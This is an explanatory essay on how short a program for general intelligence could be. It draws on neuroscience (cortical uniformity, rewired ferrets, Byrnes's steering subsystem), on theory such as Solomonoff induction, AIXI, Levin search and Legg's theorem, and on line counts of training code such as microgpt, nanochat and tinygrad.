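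Myers also imagines somebody counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must need very little information. He says a perfect emulator of the chip wouldn't include a copy of the game *Halo: Reach*. This is a fair point about adult minds, and Kurzweil accepts it. According to Ganapati, he said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until somebody trained it and gave it knowledge. But children learn to speak without anyone installing a language in them, which is unlike how a processor gets its games. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long a program must be if it can learn what it needs to know.

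### How much of the brain is learning algorithm?

One reason to think 1% could be enough is that much of the brain's DNA must be for keeping cells alive. Neurons need membranes, a blood supply and fatty insulation, and they pass signals through elaborate chemistry that an artificial network replaces with multiplication and addition. An AGI could do without all of that. Nobody knows how much of the brain's specification is for these things, but it could easily be most of it.

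The brain is also very repetitive, and instructions for a repeated part count only once, much as a wider digit reader needs hardly any more code. In a passage that Myers quotes, Kurzweil says that the cerebellum, a region involved in skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. He thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives a lower number in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he describes the cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers.

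Kurzweil put the design of the cerebellum at "a few tens of thousands of bytes". At 10 bytes a line, this would be 2,000 to 5,000 lines for a structure that contains more than half of the brain's neurons. If the cortex needed ten times as much, the total would be close to Carmack's estimate, and no other biological figure comes closer. Kurzweil did not explain how he reached his figure. He said researchers had already reverse-engineered the cerebellum, but his evidence was a simulation with far fewer neurons that got similar results to a real cerebellum on tests of skill learning.

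Nobody can make such a count for the cortex, because nobody knows how it works. Byrnes writes that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and that the simulations supporting some of them are toy models of no practical use. But he believes that the cortex contains a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

His main reason is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a more or less similar algorithm. An adult's cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, so if the hypothesis is right, one algorithm can do all these jobs when it receives different signals. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, acknowledges that the cortex isn't literally uniform. Some areas have three layers and others six or more, the shapes of the neurons vary, and the wiring between areas follows a systematic plan. He compares these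 variations to running one learning program with different settings in different places.

He supports this by pointing out that the three-layered areas shade gradually into the six-layered ones, with intermediate forms between them. It is easy to change one version of an algorithm gradually into another. A programmer can shrink one layer of a neural network a little at a time until it disappears, and the network can still learn at every stage. But there is no series of useful programs leading from one that sorts a list to one that solves logic problems. The gradual change in the cortex is what one would expect if its parts shared an algorithm, although similar anatomy can't prove that they do, because even two computer chips that look alike under a microscope may do quite different things.

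### The rewired ferrets

Neural Networks and Deep Learning describes a ferret experiment, published in *Nature* in April 2000, that tested part of this idea more directly. Mriganka Sur's team operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In a normal ferret, these signals go to the visual cortex, which contains small slabs of neurons called orientation columns. Each column responds best to edges at a particular angle, and the columns form an orderly map.

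Orientation columns and a map of them then began to develop in the auditory cortex. The map was less orderly than a normal one but unmistakably similar. The team also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights flashing from different directions. They learned to do this, which suggests that they could see at least crudely with a part of the brain that usually processes sound.

Given these visual signals, the auditory cortex organised itself much as the visual cortex does. It probably could not have done so if its algorithm worked only for sound. At least some of the visual cortex's structure therefore comes from its input, so a designer could write one algorithm for both senses and let the input produce the differences between them.

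Nielsen calls the result astonishing but limited. The behavioural tests measured only very gross aspects of vision, so they don't show that the ferrets saw well. The map may be untidy because the auditory cortex has some innate adaptations to sound, or because the operation disturbed the signals. Since the visual and auditory cortex both process information from a sense organ, the experiment is good evidence for a common algorithm in the sensory cortex, but only a hint about planning or language.

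Another of Byrnes's arguments applies to those abilities too. Humans have invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. Evolution could not have provided a special mechanism for rocket engineering, so some general ability must have been enough. That ability needn't be a single algorithm, since people might combine many older mechanisms in new ways, but together those mechanisms must be able to handle subjects that no ancestor ever faced.

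Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. If so, most of the learning algorithm is probably older than our species, and the change that mattered may have been as simple as growing more cortex. This is nearly the reverse of Nielsen's guess, since it would put the algorithm mainly in the 96% of DNA that his calculation leaves out. We could then infer very little about its length from his 15.6 MB.

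### Minsky's many mechanisms

Minsky thought that no such core exists. In his "Society of Mind" theory, intelligence comes from many simple processes, which he called agents, each working in its own way. He later cited anatomy, writing that the brain has "hundreds of different regions and nuclei", each with significantly different architecture, and that many of them contribute to different mental activities. Kurzweil has said much the same. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, on the same page as his figure of 12 million bytes, he describes the brain as hundreds of regions with different neurons, different wiring and "different principles of operation". A short genome doesn't rule this out, since 12 million bytes divided among 300 regions would give each 40,000 bytes, or about 4,000 lines.

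Nielsen lists other evidence for Minsky's view. Evolutionary psychologists have found behaviours common to all human cultures, such as music, dance, the taboo on incest between mother and son, swear words, pronouns and verbs. Many abilities also depend on particular areas of the brain, which are in similar places in everybody. Both findings suggest that specialised behaviours are innate.

The brain's consistent layout and innate behaviours are weaker evidence against a common algorithm than they look. The visual cortex is in the same place in everyone because the signals from the eyes arrive there, and the ferret experiments show that its internal organisation can depend on those signals. A behaviour can also be innate even if the animal has to learn it. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a circuit for judging whether a song sounds right, but doesn't know how to sing. It tries sounds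 at random, keeps the ones that score well and ends up with the same song as every other bird of its species. The only innate parts are the circuit and a general method of trial and error.

An AGI would still need code for the judge, so Minsky's objection is most serious for the parts of the brain that don't learn in this way.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that at first its output is no more useful to the animal than chance. This learning part consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is mostly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth and contain many innate reactions. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to another that makes the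 mouse run away.

Studies of newborns offer some support. Byrnes cites a 2023 article by the psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who hold that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, and flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. A three-month-old baby has also been awake for about four million seconds, so even an early skill may be learned.

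A part of the brain that learns from scratch can still need a long specification. Byrnes lists what has to be innate in it: the rules for changing connections, the rules for producing output, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns. The digit reader's 40 lines include a simple version of each, but the brain's versions could be far more complicated. Byrnes says that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still fit his definition, although he doesn't believe there are that many. His claim that 90% of the brain learns from scratch is therefore about volume, and it is almost no evidence of how much code the brain needs. The argument for a short program also requires cortical uniformity.

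The steering part, by contrast, probably has a small volume but a long specification. It has to contain a separate circuit for each reflex and drive, and it has more types of cells than the cortex. These circuits can be very specific. Byrnes cites one in mice that makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and one in rats that increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. If most of the brain's specification consists of circuits like these, Carmack's premise looks quite reasonable, because an AGI doesn't need circuits such as the one for salt appetite.

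It might not be able to drop them all, however. The steering part also sends the learning part the signals it learns from, much as one line of the digit reader's code measures the error in each answer. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents an argument its author has made since 2016, that the brain probably has many highly specific cost functions, which are measures of how badly a system is doing. Evolution would have built them to train different areas of the cortex in what the animal needs to know. If an AGI needed 1,000 such functions at 50 lines each, they would add 50,000 lines, as much as the top of Carmack's range, but 20 of them would add only 1,000. Carmack hopes that something like curiosity could replace many separate reward rules, which would keep the number of functions low.

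Zador thinks innate preparation matters a good deal even for abilities people have to learn. He told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that humans spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do, but that our circuits are also "primed and ready to learn language". A program without this priming might still learn a language if it had enough text, so leaving the priming out could shorten the program but increase the data it needs. Carmack could probably accept that exchange, since he plans a long course of lessons for his AGI. Chollet would find it harder to accept because his definition of AGI leaves little room for extra practice.

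## What does mathematics say about how short a general learner can be?

Theorists have designed programs that have no built-in knowledge of the world, yet could in principle learn any pattern a computer can generate, or solve any problem whose answer is easy to check. Each takes only a few dozen lines to write down, far fewer than even Chollet's estimate, but needs far more computing time than anyone will ever have.

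### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for predicting the next symbol of any sequence. Take every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far, and give each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. The probability that a 1 comes next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output a 1 next. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states the rule in two formulas:

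M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Probability of a 1 after x = M(x1) / M(x)

Suppose that only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32:8:1. If the 10-bit and 15-bit programs output a 1 next and the 12-bit program outputs a 0, the probability of a 1 is 33/41, or about 80%. If a 1 does appear, the 12-bit program no longer fits and its weight no longer counts. Infinitely many programs actually fit any data, but their total weight never exceeds 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

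The rule learns quickly. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the rule makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. That program always fits the data, so the total weight never falls below 2^(−1000). Whenever the rule guesses wrong, at least half the remaining weight was on programs that don't fit the new symbol, and this weight drops out. The total starts at 1 or less, so it can halve at most 1,000 times. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove a similar bound for random processes, such as a biased coin.

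If a designer builds in facts that shorten the description of the world by a million bits, the limit on the learner's mistakes falls by a million.

In *The New AI*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) describes a small version that anyone could run, which combines the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs. If one program always correctly predicted whether the market would rise, and all started with equal weight, the mixture would make at most nine wrong predictions before that program outweighed all the others combined.

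The calculation never finishes if the mixture includes every possible program, but a short program can approximate it in stages. At stage i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^i steps, adds up the weights of those that fit, and prints the resulting probability. The interpreter this requires can be tiny. Chaitin fits one into a single line of LISP in *A New Version of Algorithmic Information Theory*. The estimates eventually converge, but nobody can tell when they are close, because some programs take an extremely long time to produce their next symbol, others never produce one, and no general method can distinguish them.

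### AIXI

Prediction alone doesn't tell an AGI what to do. Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combines Solomonoff's rule with planning in an agent called AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* episode, he claimed that "one single equation" can describe intelligence. In the notation of Veness and colleagues, the action at time t is

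a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weighting. Each program q is a possible description of the world, which takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. The sum covers every q that reproduces the agent's whole history and then continues with the particular future under consideration.
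- [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] is the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead.
- The alternating Σ and max signs cover the steps in between. Each Σ averages over what the world might do (o is an observation and r a reward), and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
- arg max picks the action that begins the best plan. The agent takes it, sees what happens and calculates everything again.

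Suppose two descriptions fit the agent's history. In both, each press of a left button gives a reward of 1. A right button gives nothing in the first description, which is 10 bits long, and 3 in the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter description has four times the weight, so its probability is 80%. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because pressing right gives only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. With three presses remaining, it tries the right button first. If it gets 3, it presses right twice more for a total of 9, and otherwise it presses left twice for a total of 2. The average is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, compared with 3 for pressing left every time. Carmack suspected that curiosity was one of the missing insights, but AIXI explores without a separate rule for it.

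According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. But this average depends on the language used to measure simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights that strongly favours environments where the agent never gets another reward if it departs from a fixed routine. An agent with these weights may follow the routine forever and never find out that it could have departed from it and still received rewards. A predictor recovers from a bad choice of language after a limited number of mistakes, but an agent can avoid the experience that would correct it. Even with unlimited computing time, AIXI would therefore need a sensibly chosen language.

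Like Solomonoff's rule, AIXI never finishes its computation. Hutter called it "completely useless from a practical point of view" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, though he values it as a standard to approximate. He also designed a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate their own future reward. In every cycle, it then runs all the programs with such proofs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. This takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle. For a program of 10,000 lines, which holds about 800,000 bits after compression, 2^l has more than 240,000 digits.

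### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a short method, now called Levin search, that is certain to finish if a solution exists. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the running time, and stops at the first correct answer.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple variant that puts the programs in a numbered list. Program 1 runs at every second step, program 2 at every second remaining step, and so on. The first 16 steps go to programs 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 5. If program 3 can find and check the answer in 100 steps, it runs at every eighth step from step 4 and finishes at step 796, about eight times as many steps as it would take on its own. If only program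 20 can find the answer, and it also needs 100 steps, it finishes after about 104 million steps.

In Levin's version, the slowdown is up to 2^ℓ, so each extra bit doubles the maximum. The table shows how long the search could take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, if the right program needs 1,000 steps.

| Length of the right program | Search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
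| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years |

At two bits per character, an average line of source code contains 80 bits, so the search could take nearly three times the age of the universe to find a single line.

### Why length alone is the wrong test

If running time didn't matter, the length of an AGI would hardly be worth debating. AIXItl needs a proof checker as well as an interpreter, but it would probably still fit within the thousand lines that Nielsen thinks are too few. His doubt is reasonable only if he means a program that people could run. A claim that an AGI can be short is useful only if, like Carmack's, it is about a program that works with the hardware and data we have.

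Hutter proved that a short program can be nearly as fast as any other when the input is large enough. The short program is his 2002 algorithm, which searches for proofs that some program does the required job within a certain time, and spends most of its time running the fastest one found so far. For any well-defined problem, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves it, plus some extra terms.

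One of the extra terms, however, is a fixed delay of more than 2^n steps, where n is the length of the proof in bits. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous", and Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown of this algorithm and of AIXItl far above 10^1000. Programmers avoid such delays by writing a good method themselves instead of having the computer search for one. Most of the lines in a practical AGI would presumably serve this purpose, and no theorem establishes how many it needs.

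### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's rule is short and universal but impossible to compute. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved that no computable predictor can be both short and nearly as general, even with unlimited time and data.

In Legg's definition, a predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far, always halts, and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Let K(p) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor p. If p can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits, then

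K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof takes any predictor p and builds a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of p's guess. If p guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions that flip its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. But p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n and fails on this one, so this sequence's complexity must exceed n. Therefore, K(p) + c > n.

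So there is a sequence, with a description barely longer than 10,000 lines, that a 10,000-line AGI could never learn to predict. If a computer could in principle imitate a brain, some sequences would be beyond people too. An AGI only has to match people, so it doesn't need to learn every sequence.

Legg also showed that a simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a billion random digits. The program learns the block from the data, just as the digit reader learns its weights.

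Legg also describes a short predictor that learns any sequence that some program can generate fast enough, taking fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol for all n beyond some point. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next symbol. A sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol for infinitely many n. For n = 300 this is about 10^90 steps, so no physical process could keep producing such a sequence. If everything an AGI has to predict comes from computable physical processes, the theorem gives no reason to think that its program must be long.

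This predictor is as impractical as Levin search. After 30 symbols it may need 2^62 steps for its next guess, or 146 years at a billion steps a second. A useful predictor has to be much faster, but then Legg's proof applies again, and the predictor fails on some sequence that takes only a little longer to compute than its own guesses. Pseudorandom numbers, which encryption depends on, are a similar case in practice. Short programs generate them, but they look random to any fast method that lacks the key. People can't predict these numbers either, and we still consider people intelligent.

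Legg drew the gloomier conclusion that elegant and highly general computable theories of prediction "simply do not exist". He also proved that above some level of complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a predictor learns everything up to that level. A thousand bits is about a dozen lines of code. So even if somebody wrote a very general learner, they would have to demonstrate its generality mainly by experiment.

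### No-free-lunch theorems

A no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a simple version. Suppose a learner has to label objects and sees the right labels for some of them. If every possible labelling is equally likely, its expected error rate on the rest is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of different labels.

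Four pictures can be labelled 0 or 1 in 16 ways. After the learner has seen three labels, two labellings remain, one for each possible label of the fourth picture. They are equally likely, so any method of predicting the fourth label is right half the time. With ten possible labels, the digit reader would get 90% of new images wrong, no matter how many it had trained on.

Real digit readers do far better, so the labels of real images don't come from such a distribution. When every labelling is equally likely, the labels are almost certainly noise with no short description, because compressible strings are so rare. The theorem rules out a learner with no inductive bias, meaning no assumptions about which patterns are more likely, but it doesn't require those assumptions to be long. Solomonoff's bias is the formula 2^(−ℓ), and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role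 of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data have low complexity. A bias that also makes learning fast may take many more lines, and attempts to scale down the universal methods suggest what it must contain.

### The AIXI approximation

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation to AIXI by replacing both halves of the equation. Their agent considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and it gives simpler rules more weight. It simulates only a few hundred or a few thousand of the possible futures, chosen at random but concentrated on the promising ones.

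They tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules. With enough experience, it came close to the best possible score on eight of them. A cycle in the table is one action and its result.

| Problem | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Find cheese while seeing only the nearest walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| One-dimensional maze | Reach the third of four cells without seeing where it is | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
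| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit down to listen and stand up to open | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
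| Kuhn poker | Play poker with three cards against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game *Pac-Man* in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

One algorithm learned all nine problems, which is real generality on a small scale, although the researchers chose settings such as the length of its memory separately for each problem. The agent needed half a million moves to learn tic-tac-toe, far more than a child needs, so it would do badly on Chollet's test. Veness and colleagues wrote that expecting it to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic, because rules about recent bits can't capture such patterns without a prohibitive amount of experience. They gave up most of what made AIXI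 universal when they replaced all programs with a class simple enough to compute.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber tried to use experience to shorten the search over general programs. His system, OOPS, is a form of Levin search that stores every successful program. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs, which can copy stored code and change how likely the search is to try particular instructions. Schmidhuber's version took a dozen pages of C, including comments and documentation, which made up most of it. This is about 600 lines at 50 lines a page.

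He tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short program can generate all of them by calling itself to move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest disk, and calling itself again to put the others back on top.

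Starting from scratch, OOPS couldn't solve the Towers of Hanoi with more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks first, each of which was to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general solution to these within about 0.3 days. A few days later, it found a program of ten instructions that solved the puzzle for every size up to 30 disks. All 60 tasks took about four days.

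The first three of the ten instructions made the search more likely to try instructions that had worked on the easier tasks. This raised the probability of finding the right program from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Experience had in effect shortened the program's description from about 44 bits to 33. Each bit saved halves the search, and Schmidhuber estimated the gain at a factor of about 1,000.

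Schmidhuber also gave OOPS instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, made some useful instructions more likely at the start, and chose the easier tasks. He was open about this help, and calculated that with only the seven most relevant instructions the system could have solved ten disks in under an hour without any training. A general search can therefore be a few hundred lines long and still depend on knowledge that somebody must already have and put into its language and training tasks, even if that knowledge doesn't take many lines.

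More hardware wouldn't remove that dependence. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might find an additional program of 200 bits, which is two or three lines of code, in a minute. He estimated that OOPS would still fail to find 300-bit programs for centuries.

### Recent successors

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, a universal agent that predicts the total reward that will follow an action instead of modelling the environment that produces it. AIQI rounds the reward down to one of a fixed number of levels, which makes this a problem of predicting symbols. With 100 levels, the rounding error is always less than 0.01. Changing what the agent predicts doesn't make it feasible to search through all programs. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing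 power for steady gains in intelligence, and calls them more interesting in theory than in practice.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* connects the theory to language models. They also predict the next symbol from all those before it, but training adjusts the weights of one large network instead of searching through every program. This restricts the patterns they can learn, but makes learning fast enough to be practical.

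## How much code trains today's AI models?

Language models are the closest thing to a practical test of the idea that general intelligence needs only a short program. They can write code, translate and answer questions on most subjects, and some of the programs that train them are public, so anyone can count the lines.

### A language model in 200 lines

*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) presents a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The program uses no outside libraries such as PyTorch. It learns from a list of 32,033 first names and then makes up new ones.

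It first turns text into numbers called tokens. The letters a to z become 0 to 25, and 26 marks the start and end of a name, so "emma" becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26.

The network then predicts each token from the ones before it. For "Emma", it makes five predictions, from the first e to the marker after the final a. For each one, the network looks up 16 numbers that represent the current token and 16 that represent its position, and adds the two sets. A mechanism called attention mixes in information from the earlier tokens. Further layers of arithmetic turn the result into 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and the program converts these to probabilities. The network has 4,192 weights, which start out random.

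Next, the program measures the error, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. An untrained network guesses about evenly among the 27 tokens, giving each a probability of about 3.7%, so the loss starts at about −ln(1/27), or 3.3. A network that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

To reduce the loss, the program has to calculate how much each weight affects it, a quantity called the gradient. Suppose a is 2, b is 3 and the loss is a × b + a, which is 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4. The program records every addition, multiplication and other operation it performs. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying the effects along each path, and gets the gradients for all 4,192 weights in one pass. This takes about 40 lines of code.

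The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It uses a rule called Adam, which divides a running average of the weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. This lets weights with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. On the first step, every weight that affected the loss moves by roughly 0.01.

The program repeats these steps for 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop. By then the loss is around 2.37, so the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 9%. To make up a name, the program starts with the marker, draws a letter at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds that letter back in and repeats until it draws the marker again. Karpathy's run produced some real names, such as Anna and Lara, and some plausible invented ones, such as Kamon and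 Vialan.

In the comments under the source file for Karpathy's 200-line *microgpt*, one programmer offers a GPT-style program of 117 lines that also uses no outside libraries.

Karpathy writes that his file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency", but the efficiency matters a great deal. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so microgpt does about three million operations a second. Training *nanochat*, his small chatbot program, takes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, according to its notes. At microgpt's speed this would take more than 400,000 years. Nanochat does it in about four hours on eight GPUs, roughly a billion times as fast.

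### A chatbot in 8,304 lines

Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025. It has 8,304 lines in 44 files and covers every stage from raw text to a web page where a user can talk to the model. The training run costs about $100.

Many of the extra lines speed up the program by dividing the work among GPUs, keeping them supplied with text, and storing numbers with fewer digits. Others save the weights, test the model on standard exams, or run the web page. These are useful to the person running the program but don't make the model more capable.

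Some of the lines do add abilities. After its first round of training, the model can only continue a document. Nanochat then trains it on conversations, so that it answers questions, and finally on maths problems, where it learns from whether its own attempts were right. In the example run, its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 2.5% to 4.6% after the conversations and to 7.6% after the maths training. Karpathy notes that training on conversations needs no new algorithm, because the program just swaps one set of documents for another. The maths stage needs new code to generate and score answers, but all of nanochat, including this stage, is only 8,304 lines.

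The model isn't very good. It got 31.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%, and Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. He used the same program to train a larger model for about $800. That model does better than GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, but he says it falls far short of GPT-5. As with the digit reader, training a bigger model takes hardly any new code. In the 2026 version of *nanochat*, the user sets the number of layers, and the program calculates the network's width, the length of training and the other settings from that number.

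Speed is hard to separate from ability. Wang describes an addition to nanochat called value embeddings, which are lookup tables that hold about 55% of the model's weights but need almost no arithmetic. If a change like this lets the model learn more from the same amount of computing, it counts as efficiency in Karpathy's sense, but it also gives a developer with a fixed budget a more capable model. Calling it "just efficiency" is therefore accurate for what the algorithm could learn with unlimited time, but much less so for the models people can actually train.

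### Production frameworks

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several. Suppose a layer has 8,192 outputs and there are four GPUs. Each GPU can store the weights for 2,048 outputs and calculate only those, then the four combine their results. Apart from rounding, the answer is the same as a single GPU with enough memory would give. But developers have to write the code that divides the weights, moves results between the GPUs, and does the same in reverse for the gradients.

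*TorchTitan* (2024) describes an open framework for training AI models and compares its length with that of two older ones. TorchTitan has 7,000 lines of core code and 9,000 in total. Nvidia's Megatron-LM has 93,000 core lines and 269,000 in total, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed has 94,000 core lines and 194,000 in total.

TorchTitan's developers also tested whether splitting the work affected what a model learned. They trained a model of eight billion weights for 3,000 steps with several combinations of splitting methods and other speed-ups, and checked whether the loss fell in the same way as it did with a simpler method they trusted. Code that passes such a test is meant to add scale and speed without adding a new way of learning.

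The comparison somewhat favors TorchTitan. Its developers contributed to PyTorch's features for splitting models, so some of the code TorchTitan relies on is in PyTorch and isn't counted in its 9,000 lines. Megatron-LM also supported a few features that TorchTitan did not yet have.

Code can also be long because it supports many options. In *XStack* (2026), AI agents rewrote machine-learning programs from PyTorch in JAX, a rival library from Google. Most of the 44 successful versions were between half and twice as long as the original, and 16 were longer than the original. But the two largest originals, both libraries, shrank to a fraction of their size because the agents left out options the main experiment didn't need. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models wrote versions of under 1,000 lines even when the original was ten times as long. So a long research library may contain a short program for any one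 experiment, though most ordinary research code has much less to cut.

### Does the library count?

In September 2022, John Clark posted Carmack's estimate to an internet discussion group under the title *The code for AGI will be simple*. Telmo Menezes replied that "a few lines of code in contemporary Python mobilize decades upon decades" of earlier programmers' work, and asked how many lines there were in the Linux kernel (Clark, 2022).

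Menezes is right about the history. OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, a page by the makers of a smaller rival library, counts 920,576 lines in the compiled part of PyTorch, excluding its Python code and tests. Debian's *Statistics* counts 1.49 billion lines across all the packages in one recent release of that version of Linux. That total is an outer limit for the whole software stack, since most of the packages have nothing to do with training a neural network.

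The usual reply is that a general-purpose library is no more part of the learning algorithm than the processor is. A good test is to replace the library and see whether the algorithm stays the same. Programmers have rewritten microgpt in C++, Rust, Julia and Zig. One of them reported in the comments on Karpathy's file that a version using NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic on tables of numbers, ran about 250 times as fast as the original. He checked its gradients against direct measurements and found a maximum error of about one part in a billion, so the library sped up the learning without changing what the program learned.

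PyTorch supplies some of the algorithm's ideas as well as fast arithmetic, but microgpt implements all of those ideas itself and is only 200 lines long. Counting the ideas that nanochat borrows from PyTorch would therefore probably add a few hundred lines to its length, not a million.

A commenter on Hacker News raised a different doubt by comparing microgpt to a raytracer, a program that draws pictures by following rays of light. A raytracer of under 100 lines can draw a couple of shiny spheres but breaks down on more complicated scenes, which is why commercial 3D engines are so long. Microgpt's algorithm seems less limited, since nanochat uses much the same one on ordinary text. But Karpathy acknowledges that in large training runs, low-precision numbers on GPUs make rounding errors a problem, and a bad choice of settings can waste millions of dollars. Some lines in a production framework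 are there to stop a large model from failing to learn.

There is also some evidence that the library could be much shorter. Tinygrad, a rival to PyTorch, includes its own compiler and its own drivers for AMD's GPUs. In *Five years of tinygrad*, geohot (2025), the programmer who founded the company behind it, puts it at 18,935 lines without tests and expects about 20,000 when it is finished. geohot argues that nearly all the code in most software exists to work around problems in other software. Tinygrad had grown by 30% in less than six months, from the 14,556 lines reported in *can tinygrad win* (geohot, 2025), and it still needed LLVM, a large outside compiler, although the plan was to remove it.

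Nanochat and tinygrad total about 27,000 lines. If somebody adapted nanochat to run on tinygrad, and tinygrad no longer needed LLVM, the code for training a chatbot would be within Carmack's range, even counting the library and GPU drivers. It would still need Python and an operating system, and would support far fewer kinds of hardware than PyTorch does.

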